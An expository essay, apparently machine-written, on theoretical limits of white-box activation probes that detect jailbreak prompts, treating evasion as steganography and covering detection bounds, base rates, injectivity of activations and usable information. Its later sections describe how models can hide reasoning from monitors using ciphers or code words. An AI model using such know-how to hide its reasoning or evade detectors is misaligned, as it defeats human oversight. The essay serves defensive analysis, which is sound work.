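# Theoretical limits on hiding malicious intent from a white-box detector

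## Prompts as hidden messages and detectors as wardens

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users can get around this training, so some developers also run a detector alongside the model. A white-box detector can read the model's weights and the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, as well as the text itself. To evade it, an attacker has to write a prompt that the model will treat as a harmful request but the detector will classify as an ordinary one.

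Hiding malicious intent in a prompt resembles steganography, the practice and study of hidden messages, whose theory sets limits on how much a sender can hide from a watcher. The corresponding question for prompts is how much harmful content a prompt can hold before a white-box detector, which works on the model's internal numbers, reliably detects it. No published study appears to have measured how such a detector's detection rate rises with the amount of harmful content in a prompt.

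### The prisoners' problem

Encryption hides a message's meaning, while steganography hides its existence. The difference matters when encrypted messages would arouse suspicion even if nobody could read them. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives the example of a soldier who exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government.

The modern theory dates from 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners, usually called Alice and Bob, are held in widely separated cells and want to plan an escape. The warden's agents carry their letters, and he lets a letter through only if he can read it and it looks innocent. An encrypted letter would put both prisoners in solitary confinement. Alice therefore has to hide the plan in a letter that resembles the ones prisoners ordinarily write, which are called the cover. Alice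 is the sender, Bob is the receiver, and a secret they agreed on beforehand is the key. Theorists usually assume, as cryptographers do, that the warden knows everything about the hiding method except the key.

Simmons's own solution was narrower than this story suggests. His prisoners also feared forged letters, so they attached authentication bits to each message. As Simmons later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, if a message carries *r* authentication bits, the prisoners can use *l* of them as a covert channel and keep *r* − *l* bits of protection against forgery, without affecting the open text. With 20 such bits, for instance, they could send 8 hidden bits and keep 12 bits of protection. The puzzle arose from a practical worry in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report the number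 of missiles, but neither side wanted the other's equipment to secretly transmit the missiles' locations.

Anderson showed how to hide a message when the cover is a stream of bits, such as a digital image. Suppose Alice can alter one bit in every hundred without the warden noticing. She divides the image into blocks of a hundred bits and uses the parity of each block (whether it holds an odd or an even number of ones) to represent one bit of her message. If a block has the wrong parity, she flips whichever bit is least noticeable. An image of 100,000 bits can then carry 1,000 hidden bits. She encrypts the message first so that the parities look random to anyone who computes them. The scheme depends on the assumption that changing one bit in a hundred is safe, and Anderson pointed out that the safe rate falls as the warden sees more cover and learns its statistics better.

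A passive warden only inspects a message and then passes or stops it, while an active warden rewrites it. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens when they rephrased telegrams to destroy any code in them. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Most detectors for language models are passive wardens.

### Activations, probes and jailbreaks

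A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, that depend on that token and the ones before it. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces 4,096 activations per token.

A probe is a small classifier that someone has trained on activations. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, built a simple one. They ran labelled prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, kept the 4,096 numbers that the final layer produced at the last token, and trained a network of 12.6 million parameters to sort those lists into harmful and benign. A linear probe is simpler still. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

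score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. The detector flags the prompt when the score passes a threshold the developer chose.

Probes are appealing because they use activations the model has to compute anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. For a 27-billion-parameter model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe across all layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein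 and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, with about 350,000 parameters, that scores every token as it arrives and takes the earlier conversation into account.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model past its safeguards so that it gives harmful information. It is universal if it works on most questions in some forbidden field. Khatri and colleagues write the attacker's task as a constrained search for the available prompt *p* that maximises H(M(*p*)), the harmfulness of the model's output, subject to G(*p*, M(*p*)) = 0, which means that the guard raises no flag. Alice's problem has the same form, with the letter's usefulness to Bob in place of H and the warden in place of G.

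### Who plays which part

The comparison between attacks on neural networks and hidden messages predates chatbots. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) asked why invisibly small changes to an image can alter how a classifier labels it. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε*mn*. With 10,000 inputs, a shift of 0.01 each and an average weight of 0.5, the output moves by 50, though no single input changes noticeably. They called this "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights rather than to the much stronger picture around it.

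Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, applied a simple filter for finding hidden messages to altered pictures of handwritten digits. They set the threshold so high that the filter flagged no unaltered picture. On a 0-to-1 brightness scale, it caught none of the attacks that changed pixels by at most 0.05, 53% at 0.10, 98% at 0.15 and all of them at 0.20. Nobody has drawn a comparable curve for prompts. The results make the filter look better than it is, because the attacker knew the classifier but did not try to evade the filter. When the classifier had been trained against such attacks, the filter caught only 5% of them at 0.30.

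They also noticed that an attack on an image classifier usually starts from a given image and may change it only a little, whereas a steganographer chooses what to send and so shapes the whole distribution of messages that the warden sees. Someone who types a prompt is in the steganographer's position. The assignment of roles below extends these comparisons by analogy and is not an established result.

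| Prisoners' problem | Prompts and detectors |
|---|---|
| Sender | The attacker |
| Receiver | The language model |
| Warden | The white-box detector |
| Cover | Ordinary users' prompts, with the benign distribution P |
| Letters that contain the plan | The attacker's prompts, with the adversarial distribution Q |
| Hidden message | The payload, meaning the harmful request |
| Key | Usually none |

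The warden's job gets harder as Q gets closer to P, and Cachin's 1998 bound relates that closeness to the error rates of any detector. In steganography, "attacker" means the person who tries to find the message, but here it always means the person who sends the harmful prompt.

The analogy is loose in four places. Bob is a partner, whereas the model is a fixed receiver with no prior arrangement with the jailbreaker. In language-model steganography, where one person hides bits in generated text for another to extract, the two sides prepare together. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a shared model, a shared random-number generator, keys and the same starting context for each text. Even then, extraction can fail because the receiver splits a word such as "anything" into different tokens than the sender did. A jailbreaker has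 to work with whatever the model can already interpret, and the model's training pushes it towards refusing once it has interpreted the request.

The missing key is a bigger loss for the sender. In the classical theory, hiding depends on Bob knowing something the warden does not. Anderson showed that Alice and Bob need not meet beforehand if Bob has published an encryption key, but Bob still holds the private key. A model normally has no such secret, because the warden can read its weights. The model may still have an advantage in ability, since a large model can make sense of text that a small probe cannot.

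Delivery alone is also worth nothing to a jailbreaker. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, make this the basis of a definition. Their concern is a model that hides its own reasoning from a monitor, and they argue that people and machines use hidden messages as a means to something, so that the value of a message has to show up in what the receiver does. They compare the receiver with a "sentinel" of similar ability that does not know the code. If I(receiver) is how much better the receiver performs a task after seeing the message, and I(sentinel) the same for the sentinel, the steganographic gap is

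Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

and a positive gap marks the message as steganographic. The lesson for prompts is that a count of hidden bits can overstate the payload. If the model decodes a request perfectly and then refuses it, or answers too vaguely to be of use, the attacker has gained nothing.

Lastly, the warden can delay its decision until it has read the start of the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguised requests often become detectable once the model starts to respond, because the answer reveals what the prompt disguised. They replaced a pair of text classifiers, which judged prompts and answers separately, with one that judged the answer in the context of the prompt. Testers they hired to break the system then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. The rate roughly halved, though 2 vulnerabilities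 are too few to support a firm conclusion. Alfano and colleagues report seemingly contrary evidence. When they replayed successful attacks, their probe made most of its detections before the answer began. But the attacking program had never received feedback from that probe, so nothing had pushed it to hide the request from it. Waiting probably helps most against attackers who have tried to make the prompt look harmless.

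### Two meanings of malicious intent

A toxicologist and a poisoner could both ask, "At what dose does thallium kill an adult, and how soon do symptoms appear?" If both type the same words into a fresh conversation, the model computes the same activations, apart from small numerical noise, and any probe gives both the same score. If a thousand toxicologists send this question for every poisoner who does, a detector can flag all 1,001 people, none of them, or a random subset, but it cannot tell which one is the poisoner.

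"Malicious intent" can mean harmful content in the prompt, which is present no matter how well the attacker disguises it. It can also mean the sender's purpose, which may leave no trace in the prompt. The theory of hidden messages is about content. When purpose leaves no trace, the attacker doesn't need steganography, because Alice's letter is word for word the same as an innocent one. Evidence of purpose then has to come from the rest of the conversation or from what the developer knows about the account.

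Computer security has many such cases. Kramár and colleagues chose it as a hard test because harmful requests there closely resemble common defensive ones. Alfano and colleagues always label credential theft as harmful, but label network scanning as harmful only when its aim is malicious. Another language model applies that rule after reading the conversation up to the passage being labeled. When its lines of reasoning reach different conclusions, the passage gets no label and is excluded from both the training signal and the test. The published accuracy therefore leaves out some of the passages where purpose is hardest to judge.

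Probes also react to how a prompt sounds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of this advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Whether a detector exists, what it costs and whether training finds it

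A probe may miss a harmful prompt because no detector could catch it, because any detector that could is too slow to run on every prompt, or because a fast enough detector exists but training did not produce it. Writers on the subject often conflate these explanations, treating a successful jailbreak of one probe as evidence that probes cannot work.

Machine learning theorists have separated the three in a related problem, classifying inputs correctly after an adversary has changed them slightly. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, one can be found from relatively few examples, though the search may take exponential time. It also constructs a task on which a whole class of efficient learning algorithms fails to find a robust classifier, although a simple linear rule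 can classify the unaltered inputs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) adds tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all slow to run.

Degwekar and colleagues describe an earlier construction in which a fast detector exists but efficient training cannot find it. Inputs of one class are a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and inputs of the other class are a 1 followed by truly random bits. The generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. A trained classifier can score perfectly by reading only the first digit, but it fails once an adversary sets that digit to 0 everywhere. A classifier with the generator's trapdoor built in would still work, because the trapdoor is a secret number that makes the generator's output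 recognizable, but no efficient training on examples will discover it. The original version tolerated only a few altered digits. Using error-correcting codes, Degwekar and colleagues designed tasks where the good classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the input and is just as hard to learn.

They doubt that such cases occur naturally. They proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn could be used to build a working cryptographic tool, and they would find it very surprising if ordinary image recognition were such a task. They add that their proof uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", which weakens this reassurance. The reassurance is weaker still for prompts, where an attacker may deliberately include cryptography and need not stay close to any original text.

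Much of what developers have measured so far concerns training. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, but that combining the scores of individual tokens differently recovered much of the loss, so the activations had contained the information. Alfano and colleagues found that detection was still improving at about a million labelled passages, with no clear plateau. Kramár and colleagues also tried passing only the prompts the probe was uncertain about to a large language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Whether a detector can exist for a given Q depends on how far Q lies from P, and more training data or computing power doesn't change that distance.

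## How error rates limit every detector

A detector classifies each prompt as coming from an ordinary user (distribution P) or an attacker (distribution Q). The false-alarm rate α is the share of benign prompts the detector flags, and the miss rate β is the share of adversarial prompts it passes. Recall, the share of adversarial prompts it catches, is 1 − β.

A detector can bring its false positive rate to zero by flagging nothing, or its false negative rate to zero by flagging everything. Keeping both rates low is hard when P and Q overlap, because some prompts could then have come from either sender. Real designers know neither P nor Q, but the limits below hold for any detector, however large, even if its designer knows both exactly.

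### Cachin's theorem

In 1998 Christian Cachin described the warden's task as a statistical test of this kind. He measured how well a message is hidden by the relative entropy between innocent messages and messages with hidden content:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log2(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over every possible prompt *x*. It measures, in bits, how much evidence a benign prompt provides on average that it is benign, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

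Suppose a detector's only input is a prompt's topic. Half of ordinary users' prompts are about cooking, a quarter about coding and a quarter about chemistry. A quarter of an attacker's prompts are about cooking, a quarter about coding and half about chemistry. Cooking contributes 0.5 × log2(2) = 0.5 bits to the sum, coding contributes nothing, and chemistry contributes 0.25 × log2(1/2) = −0.25 bits, so the relative entropy is 0.25 bits.

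A detector turns each prompt into a single yes or no, which throws information away. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that no processing of an observation can increase the relative entropy between its two possible distributions. After the detector has done its work, the two distributions are very simple: a benign prompt gets a flag with probability α, and an adversarial one with probability 1 − β. The relative entropy between these two outcomes is

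d(α, β) = α log2(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log2((1 − α) / β)

and Cachin's theorem follows at once:

d(α, β) ≤ D(P||Q)

In the example, a detector that flags every chemistry prompt has α = 25% and β = 50%, which makes d about 0.19 bits. The other 0.06 bits come from the difference between cooking and coding, which the detector ignores. The inequality also limits a detector that flags each prompt with some probability, because *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives a version that covers any score between 0 and 1.

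The theorem is simplest for a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner. With α = 0 it becomes

β ≥ 2^(−D(P||Q))

Such a warden misses at least 93% of the hidden messages at 0.1 bits of relative entropy, at least half at 1 bit, and at least an eighth at 3 bits. Cachin called a hiding method ε-secure if D(P||Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Against a perfectly secure method, the warden does no better than accusing people at random, because recall always equals the false-alarm rate.

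Alice can achieve perfect security using Bible verses. Suppose the prison lets her send Bob one verse a day, and innocent prisoners pick theirs at random from a list of 1,000. Alice and Bob split the list into two halves of 500 and agree on a secret random bit for each day. To send a 0 or a 1, Alice flips her bit if that day's secret bit is 1, then picks a verse at random from the half that matches the result. Every verse still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sent, so the warden can't distinguish her verses from innocent ones, and Bob receives one bit a day. If they had split the list into 510 and 490, the relative entropy between innocent verses and Alice's would be about 0.0003 bits, still far too little for the warden to detect her from a single verse.

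### The lowest possible sum of errors

Total variation distance, written TV, gives a more direct limit. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of prompts. A detector's recall minus its false-alarm rate is exactly such a difference, taken over the set of prompts it flags. So for every detector

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

The best detector reaches this limit. It flags a prompt whenever Q(*x*) is larger than P(*x*), which is the simplest case of a likelihood-ratio test. In the example, only chemistry is more common among attackers, so the best detector flags only chemistry. Its errors add up to 75%, which matches the limit because TV is 0.25.

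Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, apply this result to radio, where a sender tries to hide a transmission in background noise. They prefer it to a bound on relative entropy alone because an engineer can read it off the curve of recall against false alarms. If TV is at most 0.05, recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most five percentage points, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would catch at most 5.1% of adversarial prompts.

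TV is awkward to calculate for long sequences, whereas relative entropy simply adds up over independent observations. Pinsker's inequality connects them. With relative entropy in bits, it reads

TV ≤ √(D(P||Q) × ln 2 / 2)

At 0.01 bits, TV is at most 0.059, so the two error rates add up to at least 94%. Pinsker's inequality also holds with P and Q exchanged. It is only useful for small divergences, since its right-hand side reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits and TV never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − 2^(−D)), still gives a limit at any finite divergence. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's is tighter up to 1.594 nats, or about 2.3 bits.

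*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies the same argument to a related problem, telling a safe model from one that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs. If at most a share ε of test queries contain a trigger, the two models' answers to a single query have a TV of at most ε, so the error rates of a tester who sees one answer add up to at least 1 − ε.

### When false alarms have to be rare

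Developers who use detectors in paid products can tolerate very few false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. They report that an earlier version's refusal rate of 0.38% limited its usefulness in practice.

The sum α + β is a poor way to compare detectors at such rates. A detector with α = β = 30% has a lower sum than one with α = 0.1% and β = 70%, but no company would deploy the first. Detectors should instead be compared by their best recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. *First and Second Order Asymptotics in Covert Communication* (2017) treats the corresponding miss rate as a measure of covertness, alongside relative entropy and TV.

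D(P||Q) is also a poor guide, because it averages over benign prompts and so mostly reflects how easily a detector can recognise innocence. In a modified version of the example, ordinary users ask about cooking half the time and chemistry half the time, while attackers ask only about chemistry and word their questions just as ordinary users do. Cooking questions then never come from attackers, so D(P||Q) is infinite and Cachin's theorem sets no limit. But each chemistry question is only twice as common among attackers as among ordinary users, so a detector that flags 0.1% of benign prompts can catch at most 0.2% of adversarial ones.

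The opposite direction, D(Q||P), averages over the attacker's prompts, and in this example it is 1 bit. Exchanging P and Q in the data-processing step gives

(1 − β) log2((1 − β) / α) + β log2(β / (1 − α)) ≤ D(Q||P)

The false-alarm rate α is now in the denominator of the main term, so the required divergence rises as α falls. Each halving of α adds about 1 − β bits. At 90% recall, for instance, lowering α from 0.1% to 0.05% requires about 0.9 more bits.

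The inequality is standard, but applying it to prompts is a new derivation, not a published result. If α is 0.1% and the divergence is 1 bit, a recall of 16.5% makes the first term 0.165 × log2(165), or about 1.215, and the second 0.835 × log2(0.835/0.999), or about −0.216. They add up to almost exactly 1 bit, so no detector can have a recall much above 16.5%. With the same α, a recall of 90% makes the terms 0.9 × log2(900), or about 8.83, and 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.999), or about −0.33, so the divergence must be at least 8.5 bits. The table gives the smallest D(Q||P), in bits, that allows each combination.

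| Recall | α = 1% | α = 0.1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 3.98 | 5.64 |
| 90% | 5.51 | 8.50 | 11.49 |
| 99% | 6.50 | 9.79 | 13.07 |

Pinsker's inequality would have been much too generous here. At 1 bit it permits a recall of 59%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the general point that the full expression is significantly tighter when one of the probabilities is small. For a quick estimate, a formula from Gerchinovitz and colleagues becomes, in bits,

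recall ≤ (D(Q||P) + 1) / log2(1/α)

which gives 20% at 1 bit and α = 0.1%, not far from the exact 16.5%.

These figures are upper limits on recall, and a detector's actual recall may be much lower. A detector reaches 16.5% only if about a sixth of the attacker's prompts are blatant, meaning they fall in a region that holds just 0.1% of benign prompts, and the rest blend in. In the chemistry example the divergence is also 1 bit, but the attacker never sends anything blatant, and the best recall is 0.2%.

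A false-alarm rate also depends on which benign prompts it is measured on. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors set to flag about 1% of plain harmless prompts flagged 30% to 40% of harmless prompts that had been reworded. A developer who measures α on plain questions, but whose users write role-play or use odd formats, has measured it on the wrong distribution P.

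### How many flagged prompts are harmful

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of all prompts is harmful, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, called the precision, is

precision = π(1 − β) / (π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α)

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Ten million prompts include 100 harmful ones, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 benign prompts, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. Perfect recall would hardly change this, because it would add only ten correct flags. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate α would have to fall to about nine in a million, which requires a divergence of at least 14.6 bits by the inequality above.

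Security engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, because attacks are rare among ordinary events. Overall accuracy hides this difficulty. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time.

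Tests of current systems show the same effect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that check the record of an AI agent's actions for signs of hijacking. One detector ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. With the attack rate held at 2%, that figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were difficult cases. In the eleven published evaluations they checked, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that when language models judged whether other models' answers had hidden intentions, precision collapsed once only 5% of the answers had them.

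This result depends heavily on the assumed figure of one in 100,000. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of all queries in real deployments. At that rate, almost 99% of the flags from the detector above would be correct. The right figure depends on what the detector is for. It may be around 8% for a filter that covers every kind of misuse, but it is probably far smaller for one that covers only requests about biological weapons.

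Low precision also matters less when a flag has mild consequences. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system in which a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger one, and users never noticed the first flag. But passing on a tenth of traffic can raise the share of harmful prompts at most tenfold. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, at most about one in 10,000 of those reaching the second classifier would be, so the second classifier would still have to prevent most of the false alarms.

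### What a defender would still have to prove

All these inequalities show that errors are unavoidable when the divergence is small. A defender wants a guarantee that harmful prompts will be detectable, and a large divergence does not provide one. Suppose one in a hundred of an attacker's prompts contains a phrase that no ordinary user ever writes, while the other ninety-nine follow P exactly. Then D(Q||P) is infinite, but with α = 0.1%, the best detector catches only about 1.1% of the attacker's prompts.

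The defender can detect smaller differences when the same sender supplies many independent prompts. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the best possible miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate shrinks roughly like 2^(−*n*D(P||Q)) after *n* prompts, so the defender can eventually detect any steady difference. The square root law for long covers rests on related reasoning. With a single prompt, the defender needs a large TV for the likelihood-ratio test to have low error rates, and TV must be large for every Q the attacker might choose that still delivers the payload.

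Text can carry a payload even when P and Q are identical. In *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024) study how to choose a message and a text together so that each, viewed alone, keeps its usual distribution. With four equally likely messages and four equally common sentences, Alice can assign one sentence to each message. She then sends each sentence as often as an innocent writer would, and each carries two bits. Their algorithm does something similar with text from a language model, which has far too many possible texts to list. The payload grows with the length of the text, while the relative entropy stays at zero. The receiver must be able to reverse the process, and the text matches the language model's distribution, which is not quite how people write.

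A large distance between P and Q does not mean that a particular detector will notice it. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, argue that the amount someone can safely hide depends on the detector as well as the channel. In one of their examples, the detector flags a string of bits if more than half of them are ones, so 11 of the 16 possible four-bit strings pass. A sender who knows the rule can send any of 11 messages, or about 3.5 bits, without being flagged, although a better detector might notice over time that ones were scarce.

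*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies the limits on TV to the detection of AI-written text. It concludes that detectors will work only until language models come close enough to human writing. The inequalities support the conclusion that detection fails if the distributions of human and AI text converge. Whether they will converge is a separate, empirical question, for prompts as well as for text.

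Jailbreakers face one constraint that Alice doesn't. Their receiver is a fixed model with no secret key, so only a certain set of prompts, S, will get the harmful answer from it. If all of an attacker's prompts are in S, the data-processing inequality gives D(Q||P) ≥ log2(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the share of benign prompts that fall in S, and TV is at least 1 − P(S). This one-step derivation is also new. If one benign prompt in 10,000 would draw the same answer, the divergence is at least 13.3 bits, and a detector that flagged exactly the prompts in S would catch every attack with α = 0.01%.

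P(S) may be much larger for questions that both toxicologists and poisoners ask. If one benign prompt in 100 belongs to S and the attacker copies those prompts, a detector limited to α = 0.1% will catch at most a tenth of the copies. To guarantee detection, a defender would need to show that P(S) is small for the request in question and have a practical way to recognise the prompts in S.

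## What reading the model's internals adds

A white-box detector can read thousands of numbers for every token of a prompt, but these add no evidence to what the text already contains. The model computes its activations from the prompt by a fixed rule, so anyone with the prompt and the weights can reproduce them. By the data-processing inequality, the activations that P and Q produce can't lie further apart than the prompts do, in relative entropy or in total variation distance. Every limit on α and β for a detector that reads only the text therefore also holds, unchanged, for a probe.

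White-box access has two practical advantages. Activations reflect everything in the model's context, including the developer's instructions and any files, while a text filter may see only the user's latest message. The weights also determine how this model will respond, which an outside filter has to guess. Neither advantage raises the limits, because the limits already apply to a detector that sees the whole input and knows P and Q exactly.

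Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* about probes trained to find grammar in the activations of BERT, an early language model. If no two sentences produce the same activations, some function can recover each sentence from its activations. The activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and probes can differ only in how easily they extract it. Pimentel and colleagues thought it mild to assume that no two sentences share the same activations, since there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible lists of numbers.

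### Whether the activations lose anything

Five years later, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for the kind of model behind today's chatbots, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Here the outputs are the final layer's activations at the last token, and the theorem holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one over the model's random initial weights.

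The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one, and because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once. A step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot collapse a region with volume onto a set without any, so training doesn't make two prompts share the same activations either.

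They also searched for collisions directly. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same last-token activations in any model they tested. They used a distance threshold of 0.000001 for calling two sets of activations identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately and lists cases it doesn't cover, including low-precision training, the clipping of weights or gradients, and activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. When von Strauss rounded the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models to 8 bits, no sampled prompts collided. At 4 bits, a small number did, mostly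 in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and left the activations at higher precision.

Because activations are rounded, some long prompts must share the same last-token activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 4,096 last-token activations, stored at 16 bits each, can take at most 2^65,536 different values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length passes roughly 3,900 tokens. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so the count is a poor guide to collisions among prompts that people would write. This limit also doesn't apply to a detector that reads the activations at every token or reads the text as well.

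Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into a method for recovering prompts. Activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activations at the first position, then does the same for the second token, and so on. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tried on GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. The method needs the activations at every position of one layer. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient algorithm to future work.

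A guarantee that two lists of numbers differ doesn't establish how easily a detector can use the difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's next-token probabilities. In principle, those probabilities alone identify the entire prompt, but no ordinary classifier could recover it from them. Von Strauss also found that the hardest pairs of prompts to separate moved closer together as prompts grew longer, relative to the number of tokens in which they differed.

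### Information that a limited observer can use

The prompt and the activations contain the same amount of information, so the benefit of a probe must be that the information is easier to extract from the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure this. It starts with the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's theory, these messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but they are almost worthless to anyone else.

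Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class V of predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor sees X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

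I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller class it can be much lower, and unlike Shannon's measure, it can increase when the data is processed. For example, deciphering a message adds nothing to its contents but makes it useful to a reader who can't decipher it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, since the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

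Suppose prompts ask how to start or stop either a gas leak or a gas alarm, with all four combinations equally common. Starting a leak and stopping an alarm are harmful, and the other two are not. A linear probe given one number for the verb and one for the noun can do no better than assign every prompt a 50% chance of being harmful, because each verb and each noun is harmful exactly half the time, so its usable information is zero bits. If some layer of the model computes a third number, equal to 1 only when "start" and "leak" occur together, a linear probe that also receives this number can separate the four cases perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit. The prompts already contained that bit, but a linear probe can use it only after the model has combined the verb and the noun.

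This also limits what a developer can conclude from a failed probe. Xu and colleagues show that labelled examples give a reliable estimate of usable information when the class of predictors is not too rich. A developer can therefore estimate how much information a linear probe can extract from a layer, but this is only a lower bound on what the layer contains. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can build, although many researchers prefer simple ones. A defender has even less reason to prefer simplicity for its own sake, though a larger probe takes more compute to run.

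### Steganography as a difference between observers

Anwar and colleagues build their steganographic gap on the same idea. They replace the log loss with any measure of success at a task, such as accuracy, and compare the receiver with a sentinel that lacks the code. In one test, they encoded a growing share of the words in a model's written reasoning with Rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, before showing it to the sentinel. The gap, as a fraction of the receiver's benefit, rose smoothly from 0 when no words were encoded to 1 when all of them were.

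The gap depends on the task and on how much reasoning the sentinel does. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, and when the reasoning on maths problems kept its digits, the sentinel could still work out most answers from the numbers. The gap rose sharply when the sentinel had to spot remarks about being tested that were hidden with the same cipher. In a coin-tracking puzzle where a model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, sentinels that spent more tokens on reasoning worked out the code words more often, and the gap shrank.

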